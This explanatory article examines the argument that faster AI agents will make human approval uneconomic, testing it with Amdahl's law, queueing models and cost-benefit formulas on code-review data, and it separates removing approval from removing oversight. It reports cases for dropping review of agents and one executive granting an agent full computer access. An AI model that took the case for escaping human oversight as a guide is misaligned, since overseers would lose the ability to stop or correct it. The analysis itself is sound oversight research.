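# Human approval delay and the Amdahl's-law argument for removing oversight of AI agents

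## The argument that faster AI makes human approval too costly

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending payments. Organisations that use agents often require a person to approve the result, or each step, before it takes effect. As agents get faster, human approval takes up a growing share of the total time, and some writers conclude that competition will eventually force organisations to stop requiring it. Several of them cite Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up.

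Software development is the clearest example. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop, where it reads and writes files, executes commands, runs tests and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and it takes ten minutes. The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, and the work stops until somebody accepts and merges it.

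The wait for approval varies a great deal. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined agents' pull requests in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. More than half of the merged pull requests went in within six minutes, but the median wait was 2.2 hours among those that attracted comments or a review. Some of those comments came from bots, and the 2.2 hours can include revisions, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long a person takes. With a 2.2-hour wait, the ten-minute bug fix takes 142 minutes in all. Because 93 percent of that time comes after the agent has finished, making the agent ten times faster would save nine minutes.

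*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) breaks down pull requests from the same dataset by agent. The median time from opening to closing was 13 hours for GitHub Copilot, nearly nine hours for Devin, about two hours for Claude Code, under an hour for Cursor, and roughly a minute for OpenAI's Codex. A minute leaves little time for reading, so either much of the Codex code was merged unread or somebody had looked at it before the pull request opened.

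The pause in this workflow is an approval gate, a point where work stops until a person approves it. The gate lets someone refuse an action before it takes effect, and it makes all downstream work wait. Approval latency is the time from the request to the answer, including both the wait for the reviewer and the review itself. Review labour is the paid time that reviewers spend on reviews, whether or not any work is waiting for them. For example, an approval with a latency of two hours may involve ten minutes of labour.

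People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. Questions about delay need a narrower definition. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, and on the loop if the system acts without waiting while the person watches and can stop it. For example, someone who must approve a pull request before it merges is in the loop, while an engineer who watches an automatic software release and can roll it back is on the loop.

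### Tool AI and Branwen's reply

The argument grew out of an older dispute about whether advanced AI should act at all. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation worried about the dangers of superhuman AI. He and the programmer Jaan Tallinn published their discussion of it as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Karnofsky pictured a very capable AI that would work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to somebody else. If several groups ran competing systems of this kind, Tallinn wrote, they would feel enormous strategic pressure to cut the time a system sat unused, for example while it waited for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think the point very relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to win outright and thought a long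 contest among many owners unlikely.

A year later Karnofsky (2012) published the idea as a criticism of the institute. He described two kinds of program that both start by calculating which action would best serve a given aim, based on the data they have. An "agent" then executes the action. A "tool" displays the action with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and a person decides. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of how artificial general intelligence would work. In effect, tool AI requires a person to approve every action that matters.

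He did consider the objection that people would build agents anyway, to outrace their rivals. He answered that security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also accepted that developers could drop some steps of human review one at a time, such as the review of proposals for collecting data, once it had become clear that those steps worked as intended. That exception depends on a good record rather than on pressure to outrace rivals.

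*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a retrospective on the dispute, lists two main replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered that tool AI was harder to build than it sounded and not obviously the way the technology would or should develop. The essayist Gwern Branwen objected on economic grounds.

Branwen's essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to look at and what to compute is already a kind of action. Its second argument is about competition and starts from Amdahl's law. As engineers speed up some steps of a process, the slowest remaining step takes up most of the total time, and further improvements elsewhere help less and less. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts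 for half of the latency in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the overall speed, which is a severe disadvantage against rivals with no overseer. Branwen finds the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital unsurprising for this reason. As the AI improves, the gain from replacing the person grows, and at some point it may justify a replacement that is worse in many respects, provided it is cheaper or faster.

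The essay then discusses advanced chess, in which each player works with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters let the program do most of the playing but still won games by choosing among its suggestions. By Branwen's account, around 2007 more victories began to result from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Since then, the human contribution has shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

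Branwen does not separate the two examples, but they support different conclusions. The trading overseer may be right but too late, and faster review would then make the approval gate workable. The chess player's review makes the moves worse, so it would be worth dropping even if it were free and instant. The essay's remarks on military drones raise a third problem, a shortage of people. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its fleet, and Branwen sees signs that operational pressure was turning the overseers into rubber stamps.

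Branwen concedes at the end of the passage that legal regulation, idiosyncratic situations, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once (a hacked drone fleet, say) "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". This is a large concession, because it leaves only the claim that people will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. That claim describes a standing incentive to use agents but doesn't establish how often something else outweighs it.

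### The five premises

More recent writers have rebuilt the argument around agents that now exist. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models AI-assisted work with a formula of the same structure as Amdahl's law, in which human thinking is the part that more agents cannot speed up. Monperrus makes the case for code review in particular. An organisation that lets agents write code and still requires people to review it will find that the queue grows as the agents speed up, and he calls the arrangement a "dead end". In general form the argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

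1. The steps that AI performs get faster and cheaper.
2. Human review does not.
3. Review therefore comes to dominate the time and cost of the job.
4. Organisations that drop review outcompete those that keep it.
5. So organisations will drop it.

Premise 1, on the speed of AI, is empirical and well supported. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal software product without writing any code by hand, in an estimated tenth of the usual time. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests over five months. As output rose, the human capacity to check it became the bottleneck.

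Premise 2, that human review stays slow, is also empirical, and it is shakier. Monperrus treats the time human review takes as constant. A person's reading speed may be roughly constant, but approval latency also includes waiting, which depends on how a team arranges its work. Russo found that, for waits of several hours, the typical wait for an agent's pull request is about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as in an average one. His data can't identify the cause, but differences this large between projects suggest that a project could change at least part of the delay.

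Premise 3 is true by arithmetic, because the review's share of the total time must rise if the AI steps keep shrinking and the review does not. But a larger share does not in itself make anyone worse off. When the agent in the bug-fix example becomes ten times faster, the time after it finishes goes from 93 to 99 percent of the total, yet the developer gets the fix nine minutes sooner. Whether the remaining two hours matter depends on the cost of delay, which is what the organisation loses for each unit of time the result is delayed. A trading firm may lose the whole value of a trade, while a team fixing a misaligned button on a Friday afternoon probably loses nothing.

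So the step from premise 3 to premise 4 needs a further claim, that the burden of review outweighs its benefit. Much of the disagreement is about this claim, which Monperrus makes openly. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on review, and feedback routinely takes more than a day. He argues that fewer and fewer defects need a human to catch them, and that for routine changes the burden of review already outweighs the benefit. His paper draws together other people's findings on what agents can do, but does not measure the point at which this happens.

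Premise 4, on competition, is in principle an empirical claim, but testing it requires comparing firms that dropped review with similar firms that kept it. Lopopolo offers one side of that comparison, a team in which people may review pull requests but don't have to, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same practice would be irresponsible where throughput is low. The product's users were OpenAI staff and a few outside testers, which must help make mistakes easy to correct. A hospital or a payments company could not assume that its mistakes would be as easy to correct.

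Premise 5 is a prediction about what managers, regulators, insurers and customers will tolerate. It can fail even if premise 4 is true, for instance because the law requires a human signature. It can also come true without competition, because people find approving things a nuisance. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* describes such a case, in which Sam Altman resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after two hours because the agent seemed to behave reasonably.

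The evidence from code review so far does not fit the prediction well. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged agent pull requests on GitHub and found that the share with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 towards 14 percent, the usual rate for human work, by early 2026. They are wary of reading much into such trends. For 40 percent of agent pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who launched the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less scrutiny than people's code depends on whether that counts as independent review. The data also cover less than a year and come from public projects. But projects were adding review while agents were submitting large amounts of code, which is the opposite of what premise 5 would suggest.

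### Removing approval and removing oversight

The argument often moves from the conclusion that approval should be removed to the much larger conclusion that oversight should be removed. Without approval, nobody has to say yes before the system acts, whereas without oversight, nobody watches the system, can halt it, inspects its work afterwards or sets limits on what it may do. Where the first three premises concern time, they apply only to work that waits for a person. An operator with a stop button adds no approval delay, however fast the agent becomes, and neither does an auditor who reads a sample of last week's transactions.

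Monperrus shows how easily the two can be confused. His title announces the end of code review, and he argues for completely displacing mandatory human review. But his proposal has a second, independent agent check the first one's work, and it keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel design choices and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Lopopolo, by contrast, writes that humans "always remain in the loop", by which he means that they set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes. Strictly speaking, they are out of the loop when any particular change is merged, though they still oversee the product. Branwen starts from a slow overseer and suggests that there is eventually little point in having a human in the loop at all. Yet one of the essay's examples of where this leads is a Pentagon discussion of autonomous weapons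 that people could audit after the fact, which would still be a limited form of oversight.

The argument about cost applies to more kinds of oversight than the argument about time, because auditors must be paid even when no work waits for their approval. If agents produce a hundred times as much work and a firm wants to inspect the same proportion of it, the firm needs a hundred times as much review labour, assuming each item takes as long to check. The firm can reduce that labour by inspecting a smaller proportion, but not if every action needs human approval.

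Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop has drawbacks, however. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. An operator who has lost track of what the agent is doing can still stop it, but has no good way of knowing when to do so. Stopping the agent is also too late once it has deleted the only copy of a file or published private data.

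## Amdahl's law applied to a human reviewer

The premise that review comes to take up most of a job's time as AI gets faster comes from an argument about computer design. In the 1960s, some engineers held that single computers had reached their limits and that further progress required connecting many of them. Gene Amdahl of IBM disagreed in a short conference paper, Amdahl (1967). About 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs were housekeeping to manage data. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. The housekeeping would therefore limit the gain from parallel processing to five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly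 as much.

The paper has no equations, but the formula that later took Amdahl's name is easy to derive. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, and for 6 of them a person reviews the result. Let r be the review's share of the original time, here one tenth. This is the serial fraction, the part that stays the same while AI speeds up everything else. Count the original job as one unit of time. If AI does the rest s times faster, the review still takes r and the rest takes (1 − r)/s, so the whole job speeds up by

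1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

As s grows, (1 − r)/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/r. For the 60-minute job the maximum speedup is ten, because the job can never take less than the 6 minutes of review. At s = 10 the other 54 minutes shrink to 5.4, so the job takes 11.4 minutes and review makes up 53 percent of it. At s = 100 the job takes 6.54 minutes and review makes up 92 percent.

Dropping the review leaves only (1 − r)/s. Dividing the time with review by the time without it gives the gain from dropping it:

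1 + rs/(1 − r)

| Speed of the AI's part | Total time with review | Review's share | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 60 min | 10% | 54 min | 1.11 times |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 min | 53% | 5.4 min | 2.11 times |
| 100 times faster | 6.54 min | 92% | 0.54 min | 12.1 times |

The last column shows the arithmetic behind the competition argument. At the original speed, a firm that drops review works 11 percent faster than a rival that keeps it. If both firms use AI that is 100 times faster, the one without review works 12 times as fast as the other.

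But dropping review saves 6 minutes per job at every AI speed in the table, so a firm with 20 such jobs a day saves two hours of review labour daily. The ratio adds pressure to drop review only where relative speed or throughput matters. Relative speed matters in a race, such as a trade that goes to whoever places the order first. Throughput matters when there are many jobs worth doing. At s = 100, an agent that waits for each review finishes about 9 jobs an hour, while an agent without review finishes 111. A firm with only 20 jobs a day has no use for most of that extra capacity.

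Branwen makes a small error with these ratios in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. According to the essay, if a step takes 10 percent of the time, cutting it to zero raises output by no more than 10 percent. Output actually rises by 11.1 percent, because a worker who needs 54 minutes per job instead of 60 completes 60/54 as many jobs. The difference between time saved and output gained is small at 10 percent but widens as the step's share grows. Removing a step that takes half of the time doubles output, as the essay correctly says of the human overseer in high-frequency trading.

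The formula also helps check claims about how much AI speeds up a whole project. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on AI in chip design, Wang (2026) mentions that the software company Synopsys reported speeding up one selected workflow by a factor of up to 50. Wang warns against extrapolating from such figures. If that workflow took 20 percent of a project's time, making it 50 times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of only 1.24.

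### When review does not fit the formula

The calculation holds only if the review blocks the work, people cannot review in parallel, and the review takes a fixed amount of time. It also leaves out the wait for a reviewer. With a two-hour wait, the maximum speedup for the 60-minute job drops from 10 to 1.43, and halving the wait would save more time than an infinitely fast AI.

Review often delays the result without blocking the agent. At s = 10, an agent that starts its next job while the reviewer reads the last one needs 5.4 minutes per job, and the reviewer needs 6. Together they finish a job every 6 minutes instead of every 11.4, although each result still takes at least 11.4 minutes. If the agent builds on its unapproved work, however, a refusal may force it to redo several jobs. Sometimes review doesn't delay the result either, as when a change reviewed on Wednesday wasn't going to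 ship until Friday. Review delays the whole project only if it lies on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when the project finishes. In chip design, Wang distinguishes the time needed to produce a candidate design, to establish that it is acceptable, and to make or test something physical. These periods overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

Reviews of different jobs can also run in parallel if there are enough reviewers. When the AI's part takes 54 minutes, one reviewer can keep up with nine agents. At s = 10, one reviewer cannot quite keep up with one agent, and at s = 100 each agent needs about 11 reviewers. Hiring them removes the limit on throughput, but each review still delays its result by 6 minutes and takes 6 minutes of labour. Hiring therefore helps a firm with a backlog but does little for a trader who needs to act before competitors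 do.

A developer who works alone doesn't have this option. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares the developer's judgement to a lock that only one program can hold at a time, so starting more agents only lengthens the queue for review. He recommends running no more agents than one can properly review, which for most people means a low single-digit number. This advice is based on experience rather than measurement, and it applies to one person's attention, not to the capacity of an organisation with many reviewers.

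Several people could also shorten the delay by dividing a single review, but they would have to coordinate. Experiments with AI agents suggest how much coordination can reduce the time saved. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes tests in which researchers assigned parts of a task to agents in advance and timed teams of different sizes. Tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another gained almost nothing from extra agents. Even highly parallel tasks sped up significantly less than Amdahl's formula allows, so the formula is an upper bound. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) add a term for coordination losses to their version of the formula for agents, but they offer it as a back-of-envelope heuristic and have not validated it.

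The amount of review can change too. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026) puts the ceiling on speedup at 1/H, where H is the share of a workflow that requires human judgement, including answering an agent's questions and reviewing its output. Unlike Amdahl's serial fraction, H can change. At Mathews's company, an agent applied a protocol change across 67 files, including client libraries in ten programming languages, in 20 to 30 minutes. An automatic test suite checked whether the code still followed the specification, and Mathews spent a few minutes reviewing the pull request. He estimates that careful manual checking would have taken hours.

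Suppose better tests cut the review in the 60-minute job from 6 minutes to 3. At s = 100, the total falls from 6.54 minutes to 3.54. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only 0.54 minutes if the review still took 6 minutes. If faster AI produces work that takes 12 minutes to review, the job takes 12.54 minutes at s = 100, longer than it took at s = 10 with the 6-minute review. Mathews expects H to fall and rise repeatedly, since teams that save time on checking tend to take on harder projects, which bring new decisions for people to make.

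### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's formula compares two ways of doing the same job. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with more computing power usually take on a bigger job. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial fraction was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

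Gustafson's team had enlarged the simulations along with the machine. A physicist with a faster computer typically uses a finer grid or more time steps, so Gustafson thought it more realistic to assume a constant running time than a constant problem size. The parallel work grew with the number of processors, while loading the program and other serial steps took about as long as before. If the serial part takes a share r of the time on the faster machine, the speedup is r + (1 − r)s, which has no upper limit as s grows.

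Applied to human review, this means keeping the total time at one hour and enlarging the job. If AI works ten times faster, it does in 54 minutes what used to take 540. If the review still takes 6 minutes, the hour covers work that used to take 546 minutes, a speedup of 9.1. At s = 100 the speedup is 90.1, and review still takes 10 percent of the hour.

Gustafson's reply depends on the review staying at 6 minutes. Program loading takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, but reading ten times as much code takes longer. If review grows in proportion to the work, the bigger job needs 60 minutes of review on top of the 54 minutes of AI work. That is 114 minutes for ten times the output, or 11.4 minutes for each original job, which is Amdahl's figure. The reply therefore helps when the extra AI work goes into a result of roughly constant size. An engineer who used to get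 one proposed bridge design after ten simulations might get one after a thousand, and may not need more time to review it. The reply doesn't help when ten times the work means ten times as many payments for a person to approve.

Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. The example supports this. Without AI, the bigger job would take 546 minutes, and 6 minutes of review would be 1.1 percent of that, not 10 percent. Putting this share into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 9.1, the same as Gustafson's. Anyone who quotes a ceiling for AI-assisted work should therefore say which job the human share comes from and whether it was measured before or after the AI sped up.

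### The novelty bottleneck

In *The Novelty Bottleneck* Jacky Liang models what happens to human effort as tasks get bigger. He divides a task into E small decisions. A share ν of them (the Greek letter nu) are novel, which means that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. People spend effort on specifying those decisions, checking the agent's output, correcting its errors and breaking the task into pieces that an agent can handle. Each of these costs a constant amount per decision on average, so

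human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs of checking, correcting and breaking up the task. A better agent lowers the numbers in the bracket, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. This is the sense in which human effort falls only by a constant factor. Liang also concludes that nothing lies in between. Unless every number in the bracket is zero, human effort grows in proportion to the task.

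The model makes five assumptions, and Liang discusses how each could fail:

- The decisions are roughly independent. If one high-level instruction settles many of them, specifying the task takes less effort, possibly much less.
- Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant. In practice an agent might guess some decisions correctly 70 percent of the time. Liang thinks this would soften the result without changing the proportionality.
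- Checking requires a person to inspect some fraction of the output. Automatic tests or mathematical proofs could reduce human checking to a fixed amount.
- People know what they want when they start. If they find out by reacting to drafts, they have to stay more closely involved.
- The agent does not learn during the task. If it did, the novel share could shrink as the work went on, and human effort would grow far more slowly than the task. Liang considers this the likeliest way for the model to turn out wrong.

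Much of the result is built into these assumptions. Liang concedes that the proportionality is "essentially bookkeeping", since a constant effort per decision adds up to a total that grows with the number of decisions. He treats the lack of anything between proportional and zero effort as a real consequence of the model, and as its prediction most likely to be wrong. But this follows almost as directly from the assumptions, because if the effort per decision cannot change with the size of the task, the total is either proportional to the size or zero. Liang's simulations confirm the proportionality for every agent he tries, but they use the same assumptions, so, as he acknowledges, they don't prove the model.

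A constant factor can also be very large. In one of the simulations, human effort per decision falls from 1.05 units to 0.06 as the share of the person's intentions that the agent infers rises from zero to 99 percent. A firm whose tasks stay about the same size would notice this 17-fold fall but might never notice that effort is still proportional to task size.

Liang understates how far improvements in agents could reduce the need for checkpoints, where a person stops to check the agent's work. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, a person who wants an 80 percent chance of error-free work between checkpoints must check every 4 steps. By Liang's own formula, that interval rises to 22 steps at 99 percent reliability and 223 steps at 99.9 percent, although he writes that checkpoints become rarer only logarithmically as agents improve. At 99.9 percent, a 100-step task needs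 no intermediate checkpoint. The number of checkpoints still grows in proportion to task length, but most organisations care about tasks of a particular length.

The model also gives less support to removing approval than its resemblance to Amdahl's law suggests, because approval is only part of the human effort in it. In the simulation with a moderate share of novel decisions, a person spends about 0.84 units of effort per decision. Specifying takes 0.30 units, checking takes 0.05, and correcting errors takes nearly all the rest. With a more capable agent that fixes most of its own mistakes, the total falls to 0.36, but specifying still takes 0.30. Liang chose these values rather than measuring them, so the proportions are not evidence about real work. But in this model, as agents improve, the remaining human effort is mostly deciding and explaining what people want, which an organisation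 would still have to do if it dropped its approval gates.

### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the same idea. A production process has weak links if its steps are complements, so that more of one step cannot easily make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, every step is essential, and total output stays finite even if some steps have unlimited output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people must still decide which matrix to invert.

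Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some steps while the output of the others stays the same. Let r now stand for the share of total cost that goes to the unchanged steps. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/r)^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/r, the same as Amdahl's ceiling. Their baseline is σ = 0.3, drawn mainly from studies of how easily machines and labour replace each other. They also point out that the share of income going to computers in the American private sector has fallen since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if other inputs were holding production back. With σ = 0.3 and human review making up a tenth of the total cost, the gain from infinitely productive AI is 2.7 times instead of ten. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026),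 in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software, which would give a gain of 2.2 times.

The gain can fall below Amdahl's ceiling because the calculation holds the output of the human steps fixed. As σ approaches zero, the gain disappears. If a firm's reviewers are already fully occupied, it gets nothing from more drafts unless it hires reviewers or moves other staff into reviewing. The 60-minute job yields a tenfold gain if the same person used to write for 54 minutes and review for 6. Once AI does the writing almost instantly, that person can review for the whole hour and finish ten jobs. How close a firm gets to the ceiling therefore depends partly on whether its writers can become reviewers.

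Under the weak-link view, the human step could still be automated. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor criticises Jones for assuming a fixed set of tasks, and expects much faster growth because AI will be general enough to automate the remaining links sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Automating review that holds back a large volume of AI output is therefore valuable.

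Simply dropping the review is different, because the review may catch defects that would ruin the whole product. The weak-link idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the seal that failed in 1986 and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts the accident as Jones's illustration. Removing a review that catches such defects speeds up production but leaves a new weak link in the quality of the product. Whether the review is worth its time then depends on how many defects it catches and how much damage they would have done.

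## What a human review costs and what it returns

A review costs an organisation money through labour and delay. The labour cost is the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time spent reviewing. The delay cost is the loss per minute multiplied by the approval latency, which includes the time a request waits for a reviewer. A review that takes seconds can therefore be expensive if the request waits a long time first, although even a hundred hours of reviewing may cause no delay.

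In one hypothetical workflow, a retailer's agent writes 2,000 product descriptions for a catalogue that comes out next month. An editor who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes on each, so the review takes 100 hours and costs $4,000. The delay costs nothing as long as the editor finishes before the publication date. In another, an online shop's payment page fails at night. An agent finds a fix within a minute, but the engineer who has to approve it is asleep. The engineer answers after 40 minutes and reads the fix in 30 seconds, which costs 50 cents in labour at $60 an hour. If the shop loses $100 for every minute the page is down, the 40.5-minute delay costs $4,050.

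The two businesses need different remedies. A tool that halves the reading time saves the retailer $2,000 and the shop about $25. If the shop lets the fix take effect at once and has the engineer check it in the morning, it saves the whole $4,050, provided the fix works or is easy to undo. Checking afterward would save the retailer nothing, because the editor would still have 2,000 descriptions to read. The shop could also pay an engineer $480 to stay awake for an eight-hour shift, which is worthwhile if the page fails more often than about once every eight nights.

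### Why the wait is longer than the review

Even a reviewer with time to spare has a queue some of the time, because requests arrive unevenly. Three may come in within an hour after a quiet morning, and the reviewer can't use the quiet morning to get ahead on them. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to its approval is

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

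where capacity and arrivals are both in items per day. A reviewer who can handle 10 items a day needs a tenth of a day for each, but the items take longer than that to come back:

| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Average time in system | Part spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 0.1 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

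Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the capacity. If a reviewer's capacity is 10 items, raising arrivals from 9 to 9.5 adds less than 6 percent to the workload but doubles the delay. At 10, the reviewer has just enough capacity for an average day, but loses time on slow days and can't make it up on busy ones. A manager who aims for full utilisation to get the most from reviewers' wages will therefore cause very long delays.

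The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival and never pauses while work is waiting. It also assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody withdraws a request, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. Real teams depart from most of these assumptions, and waits get longer if agents submit work in bursts or reviewers have meetings. The formula also gives a long-run average, which a queue with 9.5 arrivals a day takes months to reach.

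Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study people who review AI drafts:

average wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Here v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). If review times are exponentially distributed, v is 1, and adding the average review time to the wait gives the simple formula. If every review took equally long, v would be 0 and the wait would be half as long. At 9 arrivals a day, the total time for waiting and review would fall from 1 day to 0.55 days.

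Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI can raise v. Most AI drafts need only a quick check, but a few contain errors that go unnoticed at first and take a long time to repair later. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand with little variation, while an AI-assisted task takes 51 minutes on average but varies a lot. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. They present the longer wait as a hidden drawback of AI, but the work itself is nine minutes shorter, so a task takes about 93 minutes from start to finish either way. When the team is busier, with nine tasks arriving every ten hours, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to just over three.

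Reviewers who share a queue also return work faster than reviewers with separate queues. Two reviewers who can each handle 10 items a day, and who each receive 9, return an item after a day on average. If they take all 18 items from a common queue, the average falls to 0.53 days, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies this kind of formula to decisions that agents refer to people. The designer who decides which actions need approval therefore also determines, perhaps without noticing, how many reviewers the organisation has to employ.

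Some proposals limit reviewers' workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week across all of an institution's examiners, and sending submissions beyond the cap to a separate pathway. A second queue will form in that pathway unless it also has spare capacity.

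Interruptions add labour beyond the time spent on reviews. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to twenty agents at once, each needing a decision every few minutes. He cites research by Gloria Mark in which people took more than twenty minutes to return fully to interrupted work. Twenty minutes of a $60-an-hour engineer's time costs $20, which is 40 times the cost of reading a fix for 30 seconds. This is an upper estimate, since Mark's subjects worked on other things before they came back. Danjou's remedy is to let several agents finish and review their work in one pass, which reduces interruptions but lengthens the wait for whichever agent finished first.

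### When a review is worth keeping

A review is worth keeping if the loss it prevents, minus the harm from errors it introduces, exceeds the cost of labour and delay:

p × s × L − e > labour + delay

Here p is the probability that an item has a defect, s is the share of defects that the reviewer catches, and L is how much more is lost when a defect gets through than when the reviewer catches it. The expected harm from good work that the reviewer spoils or wrongly rejects is e. The condition leaves out other benefits of review, such as junior staff learning from it.

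Suppose a reviewer on $60 an hour takes 12 minutes per item, so labour costs $12 per item and the reviewer can handle 40 items in an eight-hour day. One item in 20 has a defect, the reviewer catches 80 percent of defects, and each catch saves $500. Review therefore saves an average of $20 per item, or $18 after subtracting $2 for good work that the reviewer spoils. Each working hour of delay costs $2 per item. If 36 items arrive a day, the simple queue formula gives an average of two hours per item for waiting and review, so labour and delay cost $16, which is less than the $18 saved. At 39 items a day, the average rises to eight hours and the cost to $28, which is more than the review saves.

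When 39 items arrive each day, reviewing all of them loses the team $390 a day compared with reviewing none, but reviewing 30 gains it $132. Each additional item in the queue delays all the others, so the last few reviews cause most of the loss. The team would gain even more by picking the 30 riskiest items. Congestion is a reason to review fewer items or hire more reviewers, but rarely to stop reviewing.

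Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar conclusion from the reviewer's side. In their model, a sensible reviewer reads a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds a threshold, which rises with the harm done by holding up the queue. In one example, the threshold rises from 11 to 33 percent as risky drafts become more common. Drafts with a 30 percent chance of error then pass unread, even though the reviewer is neither tired nor careless. The result depends on the number of reviewers staying fixed.

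How long a review should take depends on how good the drafts are. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this in working time, leaving out delay. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a defect, a repair takes ten minutes, and a missed defect takes up 600 minutes of work, so finding one saves 590 minutes. If a share q of drafts is defective, the first minute of checking has about a q/5 chance of finding a defect, so checking saves time overall only if q is above 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of q. It is about 12 minutes when 10 percent of drafts are defective and less than one minute when 1 percent are.

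This is a problem for the premise that human review stays slow while AI improves, because better drafts warrant shorter reviews. Until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, however, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. A reviewer who follows the rule lets through defects in 0.85 percent of drafts whether the error rate is 10 percent or 1 percent.

However, the reviewer has to know the error rate. By Lijo's calculation, a team would need 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent. Rare disasters require far more audits. A bank would need about 300,000 clean ones to show that fewer than one payment in 100,000 goes badly wrong. Overestimating the AI's reliability also wastes more time than underestimating it. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses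 up to 33.5 minutes per draft once missed defects are counted, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses 7 minutes.

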